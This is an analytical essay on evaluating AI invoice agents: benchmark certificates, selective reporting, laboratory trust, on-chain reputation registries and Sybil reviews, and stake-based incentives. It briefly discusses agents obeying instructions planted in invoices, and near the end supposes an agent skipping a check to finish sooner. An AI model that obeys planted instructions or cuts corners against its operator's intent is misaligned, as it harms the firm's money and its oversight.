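Results from different suites can be highly correlated even when the firm isn't counting the same evidence twice. In the invented example, passes on two suites have a correlation of 0.50 across all agents only because reliable agents tend to pass both and unreliable ones tend to fail both. The firm can safely multiply the ratios as long as the results are independent among equally reliable agents, as they are here. A leaderboard can't show whether this condition holds, because it doesn't separately measure how reliably each model would pay invoices. If the common factor is general capability, three passes are three measurements of capability, and the firm still needs to know whether capable agents are reliable.

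### Whether capable agents are reliable

Newer agents are more reliable in some respects. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service tasks from τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research tasks involving web pages and files. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but the overall reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

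Consistency was the weakest part. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An invoice agent built on a stronger model might therefore pay more invoices correctly but still treat the same invoice differently from one day to the next.

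Newer models judged their own chances of success better, and the most capable ones broke fewer rules. But on τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which should worry a firm that wants an agent to handle its money. These results rest on only 26 τ-bench tasks and on a language model's judgment of what counted as a violation.

Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and a model's capability is a poor guide to how well it resists them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a correlation of only −0.31, which could easily be due to chance, between models' scores on a hard science exam and the success rate of planted instructions against them.

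Safety tests do not agree well with each other either. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and second to last on InjecAgent, which tests resistance to planted instructions. This is partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. The third test, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in recordings of agents. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69 on its main score, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results.

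In the same study, models with more general knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers added more models. They call their analyses exploratory, and the original models date from 2024 and 2025, so it is safest to conclude that the relation between capability and safety varies with the test and the models.

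These results are more mixed than those from two years earlier. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that many safety benchmarks of the time closely tracked general capability, and warned that developers could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The warning still applies to some tests. For example, Desai and colleagues found that the usual accuracy score on a popular test of social bias behaved more like a reasoning score. But they also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, so a firm cannot assume that an agent that passes one "safety" suite will pass another.

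### Showing only the passes

Suppose the operator submits its agent to 20 independent suites and shows the firm only the certificates it obtains. An unreliable agent has a 4.9% chance of passing each one, so the chance that it passes at least one is

$$1 - (1-0.049)^{20} \approx 0.63.$$

Retaking a single suite creates a similar problem, but when an agent takes several suites, every certificate can truthfully state that the agent took the test once. If the firm sees one pass and assumes the agent took no other tests, it will believe with 94% confidence that the agent is reliable. If it knows that the agent took 20 tests and passed at least one, the ratio is only 1/0.63, or about 1.6, and the belief is 61%. If it could see all 20 results, it could easily tell whether the agent was reliable, because a reliable agent would pass about 15 tests and an unreliable one about one.

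Machine-learning researchers have shown that the same selective reporting can mislead in their own field. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) makes an idea with no real merit look like a clear improvement by reporting results on 20 hand-picked datasets. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), the five most favourable of 66 datasets were enough to support a false claim that the weaker of two standard methods was better.

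### Why silence can hide a bad result

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a classic argument that hiding results should not work. Suppose every agent has taken one test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a buyer values an agent at its expected score. If nobody shows a score, the buyer values every agent at 50. Operators whose agents scored above 50 then gain by showing their scores. The average hidden score falls to 25, so operators whose agents scored above 25 gain by showing theirs, and so on down. Eventually only operators of the worst agents have nothing to gain, so the buyer can assume that any agent with a hidden score is among the worst.

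The argument assumes that operators can show a score easily and can't fake one, which digital signatures mostly ensure. It also assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion when an operator shows no score, which a busy firm might not do. Finally, it assumes that buyers know the operator has a score to show, and this assumption fails for AI agents.

To see how much this matters, suppose that only half of the operators took the test, that the untested agents are just as good on average, and that buyers cannot tell who took it. Let *t* be the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, that buyers put on a silent agent. Operators who scored below *t* will stay silent, so *t* must equal the average quality of the untested agents and the hidden low scorers together:

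$$t = \frac{\tfrac12 + t\cdot\tfrac{t}{2}}{1+t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \sqrt{2}-1 \approx 0.41.$$

Every operator with a score below 41 can now withhold it and pass as untested. Operators who really are untested lose out, because buyers value their agents at 41 when they are worth 50 on average. If only one operator in ten took the test, anyone with a score below about 49 could pass as untested.

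With 20 suites on the market, an agent could lack a particular certificate for many innocent reasons, such as the suite costing too much or testing something the agent doesn't do. The firm therefore can't count a missing certificate against the agent unless it can find out whether the agent took the test.

### A public log of attempts

A public log would let the firm see an operator's failed tests as well as its passes. Before each test, the laboratory would enter the operator's name, the digest of the agent's configuration manifest, the suite and the date. Afterwards it would add the result, even if the agent failed or the operator withdrew the agent. If every laboratory that the firm trusts used the same log, an operator with one pass and 19 failures could no longer present the pass as its whole record.

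Benchmarks differ in which results they make public. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for methods that learn from tables of data, makes all submission attempts public. The benchmark in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025) keeps a result private unless the submitter asks to publish it. Privacy probably encourages developers to try the test, but readers then can't tell whether a published score came from the first attempt or the tenth.

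The log has to record the operator as well as the agent. Otherwise, an operator could test ten variants and present the luckiest one with a clean history. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation of LMArena in which trying ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

Even a complete log will not show whether an operator has rehearsed in private on an imitation of the test. As a partial answer, *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam that the organisers run centrally, releasing the tasks only after they publish the results. Published scores can also leak information about hidden tasks, because a developer can change its model and see whether the score changes. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition, acknowledged this risk after reporting about 10,000 scores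 on the same 100 private tasks. A log that shows only passes and failures would leak less than one with exact scores, and using fresh tasks would make most of the leaked information useless.

Operators may also avoid difficult suites if every failure stays on the public record. The firm can prevent this by announcing which suites it requires. A missing result then counts against the agent, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies again. Although the log cannot stop rehearsals, it seems well worth having because it makes official failures much harder to hide, and the laboratories already hold nearly all the necessary information.

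### A single score, a profile or a minimum mark

Once the firm has all the results, it needs to summarise them. Suppose the invoice agent pays 99.9% of ordinary invoices correctly but scores 80% on a suite of hostile emails, because it obeys the instructions planted in the other 20%.

**A single score** that averages the two results would be about 90%. An agent with 90% on both suites would have the same score, though it would get one ordinary invoice in ten wrong. The firm could instead weight the suites by its own workload. If one invoice in 500 contains planted instructions, the weighted score is 99.86%, which almost hides the weakness. But fraudsters decide how often they attack. If they discovered the weakness and planted instructions in one invoice in 20, those attacks alone would cause serious errors on 1% of invoices, as many as an unreliable agent makes.

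A single score is still useful for making a shortlist. Zhu found that a simple average of models' scores on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in their scores on benchmarks of paid professional work. A more detailed summary predicted those scores slightly better, but only with some statistical methods, and Zhu takes this as a reason to report benchmarks separately.

**A profile by task type** would show the firm both numbers. A firm whose payment software only accepts account numbers from an approved list might reasonably hire this agent, but one that takes bank details from emails should not. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise argue in *EvalSafetyGap* for reporting capability, robustness and disclosure separately. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes reputation profiles by task type because an agent can be good at reviewing code and bad at creative writing, but offers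 no data on how well such profiles work.

Profiles are harder to use than a single result because the reader has to know which rows matter. Each row is also based on fewer tasks. If a laboratory splits 300 tasks into six types of 50, an agent that makes no serious errors on one type could still have a serious error rate of nearly 6% on that type (the 95% upper limit). If it makes none on all 300 tasks, the same limit for the whole suite is about 1%.

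**A minimum mark on every suite** would reject the agent if the firm required, say, 99% on hostile emails, however accurate the agent was on ordinary invoices. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They make it a separate hard constraint, which any decline in safety violates.

If the firm sets a minimum mark for every suite, each added suite makes a reliable agent more likely to fail at least one. An agent that passes each 300-task suite 74% of the time has a 41% chance of passing three independent suites and about one chance in 400 of passing 20. The firm should therefore set minimums only for failures it cannot tolerate, and use suites long enough to allow a few unlucky errors. For paying invoices, that probably means one minimum for ordinary payments, another for planted instructions, and a profile for everything else.

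### How much weight each issuer deserves

The firm also has to decide how much it trusts the laboratories. Suppose it has never heard of a laboratory and thinks there is a 10% chance that it passes every agent. A certificate from this laboratory has a ratio of about 5.3 instead of 15. Three certificates from it have a combined ratio of about 4.7, slightly less than a single certificate's, because an unbroken run of passes is also a sign that the laboratory never fails any agent. One certificate from each of three such laboratories would have a combined ratio of about 150, if the 10% risks are independent.

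A laboratory can earn more weight through its record, but the obvious figure to check is misleading. Imagine two laboratories that have each tested 1,000 agents:

| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants | 500, of which 370 pass | 940, all of which pass |
| Unreliable applicants | 500, of which 25 pass | 60, all of which pass |
| Share of certified agents that are reliable | 94% | 94% |
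| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 15 | 1 |

Certified agents from both laboratories do equally well in practice because the careless laboratory has had better applicants. That advantage will last only until operators of bad agents notice that the laboratory passes everyone. To tell the two laboratories apart, the firm needs to know how each one treats bad agents, which requires data on the agents that failed as well as those that passed. Ideally, somebody would record every applicant, its test result, and how often it later made serious errors while its configuration was unchanged.

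That is hard to collect, because agents that fail may never find work. As an insurer, AIUC should learn about losses from the agents it covers, but probably much less about those it turns away. A more practical method is to send agents with known faults to laboratories, without telling the laboratories, and count how many pass. If five out of 100 unreliable agents passed, the true pass rate could plausibly be between about 1.6% and 11%. With a 74% pass rate for reliable agents, the ratio would be between about 7 and 45. Even 100 faulty agents would therefore give only a rough weight, though they would be enough to easily identify a laboratory that passed 60 of them.

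The weight should also be specific to each kind of test. A laboratory that reliably catches arithmetic mistakes may not know how fraudsters write emails, so the planted faults should cover both arithmetic and email fraud.

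## What a track record shows and when it restrains an agent

Suppose the invoice agent has already paid other firms' bills for a year, and its operator shows the new firm the results. This track record is information about how well the agent works. It also gives the operator an incentive not to cheat, because the operator would lose future business if customers found out.

A good track record doesn't always give an operator a reason to stay honest, and an operator can have that reason before its agent has any record. A year of accurate payments still predicts how well an agent reads invoices if its operator plans to close down next month, but the operator has little to lose by sending the last batch to its own account. When a large payroll company launches its first invoice agent, nobody knows the agent's error rate, but the company would lose a lot of business if it stole from a customer.

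### The score and the depth behind it

A reputation score is a number computed from a track record, such as the share of invoices an agent paid correctly. The depth of the record is the amount of evidence behind the score. Two agents can both score 100% even if one has paid ten invoices and the other ten thousand.

A simple method called beta reputation takes both into account. After *r* correct payments and *s* serious errors, the expected share of correct payments in future is

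$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

The method starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. On that assumption, the agent's error rate is 95% likely to be below the figure in the table's last column.

| Record | Score | Expected error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 payments, no errors | 100% | 8.3% | 24% |
| 100 payments, no errors | 100% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 payments, 10 errors | 99.9% | 0.11% | 0.17% |

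The agent with ten errors has the lowest score, but it is the one the firm should hire.

The starting assumption is too pessimistic for this market, since nobody expects a new invoice agent to get half its payments wrong. A firm that knows the market's average error rate of 0.55% could start as if it had already seen 0.55 errors in 100 payments. Ten clean payments would then lower the expected error rate only from 0.55% to 0.50%. For the agent with 10,000 payments, the new starting point only changes the estimate from 0.11% to 0.10%.

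A track record can also be weaker evidence than its size suggests. Suppose suppliers take 60 days to complain about a missing payment. An unreliable agent that gets 1% of payments wrong and has paid 30 invoices a day for two months will have 1,800 payments and no known errors, although it has probably made about 18. The firm should count only payments old enough for complaints to have arrived. It should also ask who the earlier customers were, because an agent that has only paid the same twenty suppliers has had little practice at spotting a forged invoice from a stranger.

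### Public registries for agents

Each customer of the invoice agent sees only its own part of the record. ERC-8004 is a standard for putting agents' identities and customer feedback where anybody can read them. It was written for Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run small programs called smart contracts. One of its authors is Marco De Rossi, head of AI at the crypto wallet company MetaMask, according to The Block's *Ethereum to launch standard for AI agent economy on mainnet this week*. The standard went live on 29 January 2026 and has three parts:

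- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the services it offers.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback. A customer posts a number and up to two labels for what the number measures, and can add a link to further details, such as proof of payment.
- The Validation Registry would record independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the job, verify a zero-knowledge proof or examine an attestation from secure hardware.

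If the invoice agent used these registries, the firm could look up the agent's number, read earlier customers' feedback and see whether any validator had repeated the agent's work. Customers can withdraw their feedback, but the withdrawn entries stay visible. The token can be transferred, so the current owner may not have earned the record.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation entry on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

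| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of posting feedback | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
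| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 agents, or 7% of the total, had a valid file that listed a service. This count includes any service that a file declares, whether or not it works, although the paper's abstract calls these services "live". On Ethereum, 53% of the agents had no file. A single description, of a trading agent with a reputation on the blockchain, accounted for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain.

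Some of these registrations have innocent explanations. An operator may reserve a number before its agent is ready, and a platform may register agents for its users. An account associated with the platform Nookplot, for example, received 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses. But the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many agents are available for work.

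### Four conditions for a trustworthy average

The obvious way to read the feedback is to average it. Xiong and colleagues argue that an average rating can serve as a trust score only under four conditions:

1. All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few dishonest reviewers cannot move the average wherever they like.
3. Each rating comes from a real interaction with the agent.
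4. Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the registry, as people use it today, meets none of them.

The first condition fails because the registry accepts almost any number under almost any label. Base had 764 values above 100, nearly all of them revenue figures. Reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100, so a 4 could be a very good score or a terrible one.

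The second fails because the registry allows numbers as large as 10³⁸. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100 would stop this trick, but a manipulator could still post many top ratings. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, and customers hire only agents with a mean of at least *t*. After *k* extra ratings at the maximum *v*, the mean reaches the threshold if

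$$\frac{nm+kv}{n+k} \ge t, \quad\text{so}\quad k = \left\lceil \frac{n(t-m)}{v-t} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the invoice agent has 50 ratings with a mean of 80 and customers want at least 90, its operator needs

$$k = \frac{50 \times (90-80)}{100-90} = 50$$

false ratings. At the median prices in the table, these cost about 14 cents on Base or $2.75 on Ethereum. With 1,000 genuine ratings behind the same mean, the operator would need 1,000 false ones, for about $2.70 on Base. Depth therefore makes manipulation more expensive in proportion, but the price starts so low that this hardly helps. Most agents also have very little depth. Among ratings that seem to use a 100-point scale, the median agent needed only one extra top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

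Taking the median instead of the mean would protect against a single absurd rating. But a manipulator who can post as many ratings as the honest customers can still control the median, and at these prices that would also cost a few cents. A more robust average helps only if additional reviewers are also hard to create.

As for the third condition, the registry lets anyone but the agent's owner or an authorised operator leave feedback, and reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent. An operator can get around this restriction by opening another wallet. Almost no feedback came with evidence of a payment or a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services automatically. This doesn't prove that the other reviews are false, since some reviewers may have used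 a free service or paid in another way, but a reader can't tell which are genuine.

For the fourth condition, Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of one false rating on Base with the payments that agents there had received. Among agents with traceable payments, the median total was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the rating. A better score would probably bring a manipulator only part of another $0.70, so the ratio is less alarming than it sounds. They did not examine whether any customer had lost money through a manipulated score. An agent trusted with €40,000 of supplier payments would be a much better target, and the false rating would cost the same.

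### Finding reviewers who work together

One party that controls many wallets can write many reviews that appear independent. To find such Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first sent it money, then to the account that first funded that one, and so on back to the start. They grouped reviewers whose money came from the same source, even across different blockchains. They ignored sources that were smart contracts, because many unrelated people may receive money through them.

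Some of the groups look suspicious. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with a common source of funds wrote 21,863 reviews, almost three quarters of the total there. They reviewed only 312 agents, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 were never active again. The main rule can miss manipulators like these because it ignores money that comes through a smart contract, so the researchers had to trace the 80 wallets separately.

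The rule can also flag honest reviewers. Strangers who withdraw money from the same crypto exchange may share a first source of funds, and so may customers of a platform that gives new users a little money for fees. The paper doesn't mention excluding exchanges' wallets, and it gives no false-positive rate.

Its own data give some reason to worry that the rule flags genuine reviews. On Base, 770 reviews came with a proof of payment, and in 669 of these the payment code matched a real transaction. The rule flagged 713 of the 770, so at least 612 flagged reviews cited a real payment. A manipulator could have paid itself or copied somebody else's payment code, but a platform that gave genuine customers their first funds would produce the same pattern.

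Even the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain may not belong to a fraudster. Someone who wanted to promote agents would probably give them more than 70, and an automatic rating service that used several wallets would look much the same. Counting the wallets as 20 independent opinions is still a mistake, whatever their owner intended. The flagged share is therefore better evidence of how few independent opinions the registry contains than of how much fraud there is.

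After the researchers removed the flagged feedback, 247 of the 1,559 rated agents on Ethereum had no feedback left, compared with 3,356 of 4,310 on BNB Smart Chain and 24,822 of 28,592 on Base. The paper's abstract gives slightly different shares (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%) but the same pattern. Among agents that kept some feedback, the median score on Ethereum had been 11 points too high. On BNB Smart Chain it had been 9 points too low, so the flagged reviews there had mostly made these agents look worse.

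### The designers' reply

The designers did not present the raw average as a trust score. A draft of the standard published by Ethereum warns that results are open to Sybil attacks unless the reader filters them by reviewer. In the draft, the designers describe the protocol's contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and they expect others to build reputation systems on it. The contracts now in use return an average only if the reader supplies a list of reviewers.

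This is a fair reply to the criticism that the standard doesn't do what its designers promised. A firm that already knows which reviewers to trust, such as other companies in its trade, could use the registry well. But most firms consult a public registry because they know nobody who has used the agent. According to Xiong and colleagues, the systems that would judge the reviewers do not exist yet, and filtering by label doesn't help while people use the same label for different scales.

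Unlike the current contracts, the draft also limited scores to between 0 and 100 and required customers to have the agent's signed permission to leave feedback. Requiring permission would have made spam harder, but an agent could have refused it to a customer who seemed likely to complain. According to the draft, permission is only a partial defence, because an operator can still authorise its own fake customers.

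The designers intended customers to rely on validation for work with more at stake. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) reported in late April that the Validation Registry was running only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for hardware attestations. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains they studied. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that identity and reputation registries for 0G's network had been added to the official collection of contracts, but did not mention validation. The registry had probably not launched by midsummer, in which case the firm could not have used it to check an invoice agent.

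### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

An operator with a bad record can start again under a new identifier. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the consequences in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

Suppose an established invoice agent earns its operator €2,000 a month, and the operator could steal €40,000 in one day. If customers trusted new agents as much as old ones, the operator could take the money, register a new name and resume business the next day. To make the theft unprofitable, customers have to treat new names badly enough that starting again costs the operator at least €40,000, or 20 months of profit. Customers can't tell an honest newcomer from a returning thief, so the honest newcomer also has to go 20 months without profit.

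In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs and decide whether to cooperate or cheat. New players keep arriving, and anyone can take a new name for free. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept bad treatment until they have built up a record. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement can achieve substantially more cooperation. When names are free, players therefore can't simply drop their distrust of newcomers, because it would then be profitable to cheat and return under a new name.

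An entry fee would have the same effect as the dues, but it would keep out honest operators with little money. Friedman and Resnick also proposed free names that could not be replaced. An intermediary would give each person one name for a particular market, without revealing whose it was. A cheat could not return under a new name, so customers could trust newcomers from the start.

Binding an agent to a registered company makes it harder to return under a new identity, but someone determined to do so can register another company. How much distrust newcomers face should therefore depend on how hard it is to replace the identity behind the agent. A software company that has traded under its own name for ten years can launch a new agent without facing the full distrust applied to newcomers, and a newcomer without that history might offer a certificate instead.

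### More business, more to steal

A good reputation usually gives an operator more to lose, but it also brings in more customer money, which the operator could steal. *Tempting the Agent* models this conflict.

In the model, the amount of business *B* an agent gets depends on its score *F* and its record's depth *M*, each between 0 and 1. The paper's numerical examples use $B = \sqrt{FM}$, so among agents with perfect scores, one with a depth of 0.01 gets a tenth as much business as one with full depth.

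In each period, the operator can stay honest and earn a fee, which is a share *f* of the money its agent handles. Or it can betray its customers, keep a larger share *θ*, and then pay a cost *R* to start again. Customers may also require a stake, equal to a share *S* of the money the agent handles, which the operator loses if it betrays them. Tying up the stake costs the operator a fraction *a* of the stake's value each period.

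Leaving the future aside, betrayal brings in $\theta B - SB - R$ and honest work brings in $fB - aSB$. Betrayal pays better in the current period if

$$[\theta - f - S(1-a)]\,B > R.$$

This leaves out what the operator spends on doing the work well, so the temptation is really a little stronger.

The paper's basic example sets *θ* at 0.7, *f* at 0.06 and *R* at 0.05. For the invoice agent, suppose a period is one month and full business (*B* = 1) means €100,000 in customers' payments. The operator can then earn €6,000 in fees, or steal €70,000 and pay €5,000 to start again, so betrayal brings in €59,000 more that month. Without a stake, betrayal pays better than honesty in any month in which the agent handles more than about €7,800.

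Suppose customers require a stake of €30,000, and tying up this money costs 3% a month. Betrayal then brings in €35,000 and honest work €5,100, so the stake has halved the temptation but not removed it. The two would be equal at a stake of about €60,800, which would leave the operator with €4,175 either way.

### When the operator thinks ahead

An operator that expects to stay in business also counts future fees. Let *β* be the value today of a euro received next month. If *β* is 0.9, perhaps because the operator sees a 10% chance each month of having to close, a steady income is worth ten times the monthly amount, so fees of €6,000 a month are worth €60,000.

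The paper derives its clearest results for reputations that change very slowly. In the table, an agent's business stays constant as long as the agent is honest. If the operator betrays its customers, it starts again with only €1,000 of payments a month and stays there.

| | €30,000 a month, no stake | €100,000 a month, no stake | €100,000 a month, €10,000 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money stolen | €21,000 | €70,000 | €70,000 |
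| Stake lost | – | – | −€10,000 |
| Cost of starting again | −€5,000 | −€5,000 | −€5,000 |
| Value of business afterwards | €540 | €540 | €513 |
| **Total from betrayal** | **€16,540** | **€65,540** | **€55,513** |
| **Total from honesty** | **€18,000** | **€60,000** | **€57,000** |

Without a stake, the operator stays honest until its agent grows to handle about €45,000 a month, then betrays its customers. A firm that hires an agent because many others already trust it may therefore be dealing with an operator that has just gained a reason to steal.

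In this setting and without a stake, temptation grows with business if

$$\theta > \frac{f}{1-\beta},$$

that is, if the share the operator can steal at once exceeds the value of all its fees from now on. With *β* at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so temptation grows. With *β* at 0.95 it is 1.2, and more business makes betrayal less attractive. A patient operator with good prospects needs no stake in this example, while one that fears bankruptcy is dangerous even with a long and honest record. Future fees can also make a small stake sufficient. With *β* at 0.9, €10,000 is enough to keep the busy agent's operator honest, compared with the €60,800 that it would take if the operator ignored the future.

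The researchers also solved the model by computer for reputations that change faster. The simple pattern no longer held, because more reputation strengthened the temptation to betray at some combinations of score and depth and weakened it at others. Larger stakes and more patient operators still generally narrowed the range of reputations at which betrayal was profitable.

The computer solutions also compared two outcomes of a betrayal, one where the operator has to start again under a new name and one where it keeps its old name with a lower score. Betrayal was generally attractive over a wider range when the operator could keep its name, because it also kept the depth of its record. This is compatible with Friedman and Resnick's view of a new name as a way to escape punishment, since an operator with a free choice will take whichever outcome hurts it less. Customers therefore need both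 a lasting mark against the old name and some distrust of new ones.

A single theft barely changes an ordinary average rating. If an agent with 1,000 ratings of 100 steals from one customer and receives a zero, its mean falls to 99.9. A registry that wants to discourage theft should therefore show proven thefts separately from the average.

### What stakes cost honest operators

Honest operators pay for stakes too. In the example, a stake of €10,000 costs the operator €300 a month, or 5% of its fees, and a stake of €60,800 costs about 30%. A large company may be able to borrow the money cheaply, but a small one with an equally good agent may not be able to raise it.

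*Tempting the Agent* finds that if an operator always stays honest, a larger stake never leads it to put more effort into its work and may lead it to put in less. Better work brings in more customers, but the operator has to deposit more money for each one, so it gains less from improving. The paper also finds that an operator has less reason to try harder when its reputation score is higher, but more reason when its record is deeper, because improvements to a well-supported score attract more customers.

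The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents betrayal. Paying interest on the deposit would also help. If tying up money is expensive and the operator is patient, raising the stake can even strengthen the temptation to betray at some levels of business, because it makes honest work less profitable. Under the paper's assumptions, raising the stake never makes an honest operator dishonest when reputations change very slowly. The paper leaves open what would happen if maintaining the stake cost more than the operator earned in fees.

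The model assumes that customers always notice a betrayal and that the operator always loses its stake. If the operator kept its €10,000 stake half the time, the stake would deter it only as much as a guaranteed loss of €5,000. Betrayal by the busy agent's operator would then be worth about €60,500 on average and honesty €57,000, so the stake would no longer deter betrayal. Somebody also has to decide whether a wrong payment was theft, carelessness or the customer's own mistake. An honest operator that expects to lose some of these disputes will add the expected losses to its prices.

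### Whether the decision-maker wants a profit

All these calculations assume that whoever decides how the agent behaves wants money and will bear the loss. *Tempting the Agent* treats the agent and its operator as one decision-maker. The paper is theoretical and offers no evidence that real agents or operators choose this way.

Ethereum's registry provides a partial test of whether people write false reviews to win customers. If they do, they should favour agents with something to sell. They apparently did so on Ethereum, where flagged reviews affected 81% of rated agents with a listed service and 9% of those without a file. Among agents with a service that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by about 16 points. On Base, however, flagged reviews affected 94% of agents with a service and 98.5% of those without a file. Customers can't hire an agent through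 a file that doesn't exist, so many of these reviewers must have had some other purpose or simply run a script on every agent they could find.

Most of the invoice agent's serious errors will also be mistakes rather than deliberate theft, such as misreading a number or failing to recognise a forgery. No threat to the operator's reputation can prevent these mistakes at the moment of payment, but reputation and stakes can give the operator a reason to look for faults and fix them.

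Sometimes the person who benefits isn't the one who would be punished. A thief who steals the agent's private key gets the money, while the operator loses its reputation and its stake. The same is true of a fraudster who plants instructions in an invoice, or an employee who changes the bank details and leaves the country. An agent with a good reputation is a more attractive target because more money passes through it. The risk of these losses doesn't restrain the thief, though it gives the operator a reason to guard the key and supervise its staff.

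Finally, the software may pursue something its operator did not intend. An invoice agent receives no fees and owns no deposit. If it skips a check to finish sooner, the €10,000 its operator could lose will affect its behaviour only if the operator notices and changes the agent, or if the agent already takes its operator's losses into account.

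## Combining a certificate with a track record

A firm that has both a certificate and a track record for the invoice agent can apply the same rule for updating odds to both. The certificate sets the firm's belief before the agent does any work for it, and real payments then raise or lower that belief. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), a paper about AI agents in labour markets, similarly defines reputation as a client's updated belief about an agent's type. It also predicts that clients will increasingly value how agents perform on actual jobs.

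### Five hundred payments after the test

Suppose the agent passes the 300-task test, which has a likelihood ratio of about 15, and then pays 500 real invoices without a serious error. The ratio for the payments is

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{500} \approx 92.$$

Multiplying the two ratios raises the odds that the agent is reliable from 1:1 to about 1,400:1, and the firm's belief from 50% to about 99.9%. In this example a test task counts the same as a real payment, so the certificate is as much evidence as 300 clean payments, or ten days' work for a copy that pays 30 invoices a day.

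The firm can multiply the ratios like this only if:

- the agent that took the test also made all 500 payments
- the test tasks and the earlier payments resemble the firm's own invoices
- among equally reliable agents, those that pass the test are no more likely than the rest to have a clean record
- the operator reports every payment and every error.

If operators hide all their errors, every agent has a clean record, and the firm is back at the 94% that the certificate supports. If they hide only half, the ratio for 500 apparently clean payments is still about 9.5.

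A blind spot shared by the test and the real work weakens the evidence more. Suppose there is a 5% chance that neither contained the kind of forgery that unreliable agents miss, so that any agent would have done well on both. The firm's confidence that the agent is reliable is then about 90% instead of 99.9%. Processing another thousand invoices from the same suppliers would not raise it, but correctly handling a few dozen well-made forgeries might.

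### A new model after task 400

Suppose the provider replaced the agent's language model after task 400. If the firm decides that nothing carries over, it can use only the last 100 payments. Those payments have a ratio of about 2.5, which raises the firm's belief from 50% to 71%.

That is probably too harsh, because many updates leave an agent's error rate roughly where it was. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the agent's reliability did not change, and that otherwise the new version is like a fresh draw from the market, with even odds of being reliable. Just before the change, the certificate and 400 clean payments supported a belief of 99.8%. Just after it, the belief is

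$$0.8 \times 0.998 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.90,$$

and the last 100 clean payments raise it to about 96%.

| Chance that reliability did not change | Belief just after the change | Belief after 100 more clean payments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% |

The length of the old record hardly matters once it is reasonably long. If the agent had made 10,000 clean payments before the change, the 80% assumption would still give a belief of 90% immediately afterward.

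Mittal proposes the rule in the table's top row, under which a change of model cancels all earlier evidence and the agent has to start over. Like a certificate that lapses after every edit, this rule is simple but discourages improvements.

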